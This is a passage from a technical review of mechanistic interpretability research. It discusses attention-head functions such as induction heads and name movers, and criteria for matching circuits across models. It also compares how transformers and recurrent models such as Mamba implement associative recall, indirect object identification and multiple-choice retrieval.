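| Pythia | 22 (1.4 billion weights) | 28 (6.9 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 6 (1.5 billion) | 6 (7 billion) |

The gap was wider for factual recall. On facts that every model in its family knew, Pythia-1.4B took 50 head removals and Qwen2.5-1.5B took one. The most important heads were the same for easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5 but differed in the two larger Pythia models. If such results hold up, some large models may be easier to explain head by head than small ones.

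However, the counts are not directly comparable, because Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, so disabling one key-value head disrupts six query heads. If each removal in Qwen2.5 disables a key-value head, as Venkatesh's explanation implies, six removals can disrupt up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Those six would also be about 11% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 56 key-value heads, while 22 is about 6% of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads, so induction is not more concentrated in Qwen2.5 when measured by the share of heads removed.

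The difference in factual recall is too large to explain in this way, but it may come from training rather than attention. Venkatesh says that testing this would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. In models that use grouped-query attention, the natural component to remove may also be a group of heads rather than a single head.

### Heads that follow token type and heads that respond to context

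Adler and colleagues compare heads without first choosing a task. They predict what a head would do if it responded only to which tokens are present, then measure how far its real behaviour departs from that prediction.

The prediction starts from averages over a large collection of text. For each pair of token types, they record how much attention the head gives to the second from the first. Suppose the head is at the last word of "October was cold", and that from "cold" it gives, on average, 0.3 of its attention to "October", 0.1 to "was" and 0.2 to "cold" itself. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.5, 0.17 and 0.33. With $\hat{A}_t$ for the rescaled attention to type t, $\mu_t$ for the average vector the head reads from that type, and z for the head's actual output, the prediction and the deviation from it are

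$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \mu_t, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat{z})$$

D is 0 if the output points in the predicted direction and 1 if it is at right angles to that direction. Shuffling the earlier words doesn't change the prediction, so any use of word order shows up as deviation.

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by a version of this measure that averages each head's output over many contexts before comparing it with the prediction. The top 20 included three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers. The induction heads deviated from the prediction mainly because of where they attended, and the name movers mainly because of what the attended positions held.

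Previous-token and duplicate-token heads were near the bottom, even though induction heads and name movers depend on them. The averages predict a previous-token head's attention badly in a single text, because that attention depends on word order. Over many texts these errors cancel, because the head's average attention from "York" goes to whatever usually comes before "York". Adler and colleagues suggest that looking something up in context takes two stages. In the first, some heads apply the same rule at every position, such as tagging each token with the one before it. In the second, later heads use the tags in ways that depend on the text. This fits the known circuits and supports treating at least some heads as distinct parts.

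A researcher could use the measure to choose which heads to study, but a high rank doesn't show what a head does. Five of the top seven heads moved information about position, and three of the top 20 remain unexplained.

The same work also has evidence that more than one set of heads can carry a task. Adler and colleagues looked for function vector heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B, first by the usual causal test and then by deviation. When the task was to give the opposite of a word, each method picked ten heads, and only two heads were on both lists. Yet adding vectors from either list to a prompt without examples could make the model answer correctly about 80% of the time. When the task was to name capital cities, the heads chosen by the causal test reached 91% and those chosen by deviation reached 1%. So it would be misleading to call either list "the" heads for opposites, but there is much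 better reason to call the causal list "the" heads for capitals.

### What a claim about a head has to show

A researcher who claims that a head performs some computation should show that the computation is enough to produce most of the head's effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression. A comparison with random components of the same size helps rule out a test that almost anything would pass.

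If the claim is also that the model depends on the head, removing it should damage the behaviour more than removing similar heads does. Singh and colleagues' strongest induction head was almost sufficient by itself but hardly necessary. A head can also be necessary without being sufficient, as with a first-layer head whose removal corrupts the input to every later layer. Researchers can check for such general damage by testing unrelated tasks after the same ablation, and for backup heads by removing likely substitutes together.

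A head can pass both tests while the description of it is wrong, as the work on induction heads showed. So the description also has to predict what the head does on inputs that nobody used to develop it, preferably ones where a rival description predicts something else. For an induction head, a suitable text is "the cat sat . my dog ran . my cat slept . the dog barked . my". A head that matches only the current token should divide its attention between "dog" and "cat", which both follow "my". A head that matches more of the preceding text should attend more to whichever of the two came after words more similar to those leading up to the final "my", and the researcher should be able to predict how changing those earlier words will shift its attention.

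## Whether other architectures learn the same circuits

Researchers have found most known circuits in transformers, so it is hard to tell whether a circuit exists because of attention or because the task requires it. If a recurrent model without attention heads learns the same algorithm with other components, the circuit probably depends more on the task than on attention. Most studies of this question examine Mamba, a state space model. It seems to look up information in a text in much the same way as a transformer, though it uses different components and is less precise.

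### What makes two circuits the same

Because head numbers are arbitrary, researchers need another way to match circuits between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- function: both do the same job
- development: both form at a similar point in training
- position: both are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth
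- relations: both connect to similar components, as an induction head connects to a previous-token head
- configuration: both occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott argues that circuits in different models must share a function to count as a match, and that the other criteria only add confidence that the match is real. Trott compares this to neuroscience, where no two brains are alike, so researchers match cells by such things as gene expression, connections and firing rate.

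To try out the criteria, Trott measured previous-token heads in nine copies of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The copies of each size differed only in their random seeds. A head's score on a text of n tokens is its average attention to the token just before:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

The highest score in each model rose sharply around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between copies of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. The higher peak scores may be partly due to larger models having more heads, since the best of many heads tends to score higher than the best of a few.

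Head position was less consistent. The strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some copies of the smallest model and in layer 4 in others. Xu's six copies of a small model also used different heads for the same recall task.

Trott measured only where heads attend and did not test what they contribute. The models were all transformers trained on the same text, so the similar timing could come from the text as easily as from the architecture. Comparing transformers with recurrent models can help separate these explanations, although studies that do this have looked mainly at function and relations.

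### Where each architecture joins a key to its value

In associative recall, a model reads key-value pairs and must then give the value for one of the keys. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. A transformer can do this with an induction circuit, which records at "3" that C came before it and looks up that record at the last C.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on about 100,000 texts of this kind, each with 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. To find out where a model joins C to 3, they replaced the first C with another symbol, so that the text no longer paired C with 3. They then restored the model's original internal state at one position in the input to the second layer and measured how much probability the model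 gave to 3.

The position that brings the answer back shows what the first layer has done:

- If it is the value (the 3), the first layer has recorded there that C came before, as in an induction circuit.
- If it is the query (the last C), the first layer has already looked up the answer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- If it is the key (the first C), the information has not moved yet, and the second layer does all the work.

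Corrupting the key lowered the probability of the right answer to under 8% in every architecture. For the widest models, the probabilities in percent were:

| Architecture | Original text | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 100.0 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
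| Hyena | 29.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, scored slightly higher (98.9%) at half this width. It was the only recurrent design that behaved like a transformer in this test. Mamba and DeltaNet also learned the task fairly well, but they retrieved the answer in their first layer, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

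### How Mamba does both steps in one layer

A Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. Its state can carry information across the whole text. Before the state update, a short convolution also mixes each position with the few before it:

$$c_t = \sum_{m=0}^{K-1} w_m \odot x_{t-m}$$

Here x_{t−m} is the vector from m positions back, and w_m is a learned set of weights that doesn't depend on the text. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and K is the kernel size, normally 4.

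The convolution is useful because each state update takes in the vector for one position, and the model needs both symbols in that vector to store 3 under the key C. The vector at "3" contains only the 3 when the kernel size is 1, but also contains the C when the kernel size is 2.

When Arora and colleagues varied the kernel size of Mamba's convolution, Mamba learned the task at sizes of 2 or more and failed at size 1 or with no convolution. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. But a short convolution isn't enough on its own, since Hyena has one and still did poorly.

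They then repeated the restoration test inside the layer, on the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, the information about C entered the state at F, the key after the 3. The convolution can combine C with 3 there because it covers four positions, "2 C 3 F". In the tenth model, the information entered at the 3.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, since it first associates the key with the value and later retrieves the value. Whether they are right depends on how induction is defined. Mamba goes through the same two stages as a transformer, but it doesn't store a record at the value's position for a later layer to read.

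Tests of single-layer models confirm that Mamba needs only one layer. One-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while one-layer attention and Based models failed. The difference comes from having a built-in way to look at the previous token, not from using recurrence instead of attention. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers also learned from context once each head could mix in the previous key, which amounts to a convolution of size 2.

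### When the key and the value are not neighbours

A convolution that covers four positions can connect a key to a value only if both fall within that span, and in ordinary text they are often farther apart. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John", and the number of words between them could easily vary.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, associative treecall. A random grammar generates each text as a tree, in which some symbols are the parents of others. The model has to name the parent of a given symbol. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model can't find the parent by looking at a fixed offset.

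The architectures mostly used the same mechanisms as before. Attention and Based recorded the association at the value, while Mamba retrieved the answer directly. Mamba also did at least as well as every other architecture at every width, which is surprising because a short convolution seems poorly suited to the task. Some of its success came from memorisation, since the grammar made certain pairs more common than others. On pairs that never appeared in the training questions, attention's score fell from 95.6% to 68.1%, and Mamba lost some of its advantage over the other architectures.

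Without its convolution, the widest Mamba model still gave the right answer on the tree task a probability of 93.4%, and restoring its internal state at the value now brought the answer back. So this model had learned a two-layer induction circuit like a transformer's, with the state in place of both attention heads. Mamba normally learns a different circuit because the convolution makes that one easier to learn.

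It is less clear why Mamba without a convolution learned the tree task but not ordinary recall. The tree task had 20 symbols, compared with 8,192 for recall, and the models trained on it for twice as many passes through the data, so the tree structure may not be the reason. All of these models were small and trained on artificial data, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

### Induction in Mamba models trained on ordinary text

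Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for an induction circuit in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model. They used random sequences in which a token A was followed by B and later appeared again, at which point the model should predict B. For path patching, they took the replacement values from a sequence with a different token in place of B.

Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score of B by 8 to 10, depending on the distance between the two A's. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, at most 2. Within layer 17, the important information entered the state one position after B. Changing the convolution's output there lowered the score of B by at least 9, while changing it at B did almost nothing. The convolution's inputs from both A and B mattered.

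In "the cat sat . the", Mamba would therefore combine "the" and "cat" when it reaches "sat", and store the pair in its state. At the last "the", it would use the state to find "cat". A transformer's previous-token head makes the same connection one word earlier, at "cat".

Wang, Ge and colleagues call this an off-by-one pattern and don't know why it forms. The small models in Arora and colleagues' study showed the same pattern, storing the association at the next key. The models in the two studies were trained on very different data, so the pattern probably comes from Mamba's design.

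Both groups describe the algorithm as induction, but only at a fairly coarse level. By Trott's criteria, the circuits in Mamba and in transformers match in function, but only loosely in the relations between their components. In both, one component associates neighbouring tokens and another retrieves the result, but in Mamba the two can be in the same layer. Neither study compared when the circuits form in training.

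### Whether the models represent the same things

Circuits depend on what a model represents, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the features in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

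An average correlation means little without something to compare it with, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model find somewhat different features. They therefore made two more comparisons:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| A second autoencoder on the same model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

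Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match near Mamba's twelfth. An experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, gave similar but slightly lower correlations. Individual neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

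This is good evidence that the two models represent many of the same things, but it probably overstates how alike they are. The best-matched features were mostly simple ones, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark. Any model that reads text needs to recognise its tokens, so those matches are weak evidence about inductive bias. More complex features had lower correlations. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in another Pythia. Choosing the best match from a larger set tends to raise the score.

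### Indirect object identification in Mamba

Induction may be too simple a task to show how far two architectures differ. GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to identify an indirect object, so there are more ways another architecture could solve that task.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million weights, using sentences that name three people and then repeat two of the names. The model has to complete the sentence with the third name. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the correct word after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" is "Lucas". The model got about 96% of the sentences right.

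Removing either layer 39 or layer 0 destroyed the model's ability to do the task. To see which layers move information between positions, the researchers blocked that movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but only 18% included layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token mostly independently of the others.

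Layer 39's convolution moves each name one position forward before it enters the state, the same off-by-one pattern as in induction. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw this shift in a brief check of this task too. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took the position after a name, subtracted that name's average vector and added another name's. The model then preferred the substituted name more than 95% of the time.

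The averages for a name worked equally well in any of the first three name positions, but poorly in the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. Mamba therefore represents a name differently when it is repeated. In practice, layer 39's convolution reaches back only two positions, too few to detect the repetition, so an earlier layer must mark it. GPT-2 small's circuit also begins by detecting the repeated name.

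*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, says that Mamba solves the problem differently from GPT-2. The components do differ, but whether the algorithm does is still open, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out what happens before layer 39 or how later layers turn its output into an answer. Nobody in these studies looked for a counterpart to the inhibition heads that steer GPT-2 away from the repeated name. Mamba might have one, or it might mark the repeated names early and not retrieve them.

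### Gather and aggregate heads in larger models

Larger models with different architectures also seem to use the same method to retrieve information. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how models with 7 to 8 billion weights answer multiple-choice questions on MMLU. To give the letter of the right option, a model has to know the answer and find the matching option in the prompt.

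They found that two kinds of head are mainly responsible for choosing the answer to a multiple-choice question. A gather head summarizes each option, such as "B. Access Point", at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt compares these summaries, puts most of its attention weight on the best one and passes on that option's letter.

A recurrent layer has no attention weights, but researchers can calculate something similar. Writing out the recurrence of a state space model step by step, and leaving out the term that passes the current input straight to the output, gives

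$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} C_i\,\left(A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j\, u_j$$

The factors multiplying u_j determine how much the input at position j affects the output at position i, as the weight aᵢⱼ does in attention. An attention head can raise one such weight directly, but a recurrent layer has to retain information about the input at position j through every later state update.

Bick and colleagues tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. They cut each model down to the layers it needed for MMLU, and in the last two important layers that remained, they kept only the suspected gather and aggregate heads. They also restricted the gather heads to reading within an answer option and the aggregate heads to reading from the summaries. They report that these restrictions did not change accuracy, which strongly supports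 their description of what the heads do.

In the reduced Llama, one gather head and one aggregate head were enough for 66.3% on MMLU. Without either, accuracy fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. Scores on knowledge tests that don't require picking a letter hardly changed. But these two heads were so important because the model had been reduced. In the full model, Bick and colleagues had to disable about 20 retrieval heads to lower MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.1%.

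Llamba's gather and aggregate heads formed in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's. This is weak evidence that architectures converge, because Llamba learned by imitating Llama. Falcon-Mamba is a better test, and it also has these heads near the middle of the network.

### What the recurrent versions do less well

The recurrent heads are less precise than the transformer's. In both Mamba models, gather heads also picked up tokens from outside the option, and aggregate heads also gave weight to the neighbours of the summaries. The models seem to compensate by using more heads. The reduced Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its score, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. But Falcon-Mamba's heads are much smaller than Llama's, so the counts are not directly comparable.

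Retrieval is also harder to disrupt in Llamba. Disabling 30 heads lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that many heads each contribute weakly to retrieval. They say that the model kept over 95% of its performance, but its perplexity on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose by 82%, not far below the 115% rise in Llama.

The clearest evidence that aggregation is the weak point comes from an experiment that put parts of Llama into Llamba. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba in which each layer had learned separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with Llama's original. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but replacing layer 17 raised the MMLU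 score from 33% to 50%, and replacing only one head in that layer raised it from 33% to 44%.

Hybrid models seem to learn this division of labour. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating at the end of the prompt, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The intact recurrent layers could not make up for the loss.

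Bick and colleagues present their results as contradicting Arora and colleagues, who had found that transformers and most state space models retrieve information differently. They attribute the contradiction to the earlier use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The two accounts partly agree, however, because Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba associates a key with its value before retrieving it. They still differ on whether the mechanism spans several layers. Mamba may use one layer when the items are next to each other and several when they are spread over a longer passage, as in a multiple-choice question.

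### What shared algorithms imply about inductive bias

Transformers and simpler networks often learn the same two steps for associative recall. One component combines related tokens, and another retrieves the result later. This is weak evidence of a shared inductive bias, because the task practically requires both steps. A model that outputs "3" after the second C must have linked C with 3 somewhere and later retrieved that link. The evidence would be stronger if different architectures learned the same algorithm for a task that several algorithms could solve. Indirect object identification could be such a task, but the Mamba circuit is too incomplete to tell.

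The results are also consistent with the view that attention changes the inductive bias. Two models can learn the same algorithm even if one learns it much less easily or carries it out less well. Mamba couldn't learn ordinary recall without its convolution, and a single attention head improved Llamba's retrieval considerably. This helps explain why Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba needed far more examples than a transformer to learn to copy. On this evidence, attention's main advantage in recall is that it can select one position precisely at any distance.

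The evidence best supports those who doubt that inductive bias is a single quantity. Mamba, Hyena and H3 are similar in many ways, but their scores on associative recall ranged from 90% to almost zero. Widening a kernel from one position to two turned failure into success, and removing the convolution changed which circuit Mamba learned on the tree task. Labels such as "recurrent" are too broad to predict these differences.

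These studies don't show that findings about LSTMs or MLPs carry over to transformers, because none of them looked for the circuits in LSTMs or MLPs. Modern recurrent designs are also a biased sample of the alternatives to attention. Researchers have used associative recall to guide the design of new architectures, including Based, so the designs they keep are likely to be ones that can imitate what attention does.

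The comparison also bears on whether a head is a natural unit. In Mamba, a convolution can perform the function of a previous-token head, and the state can perform that of an induction head. "Induction head" is therefore best understood as a function that different components can perform. A researcher who moves from a transformer to a recurrent model can expect to find the same function, but has to work out again which components perform it.
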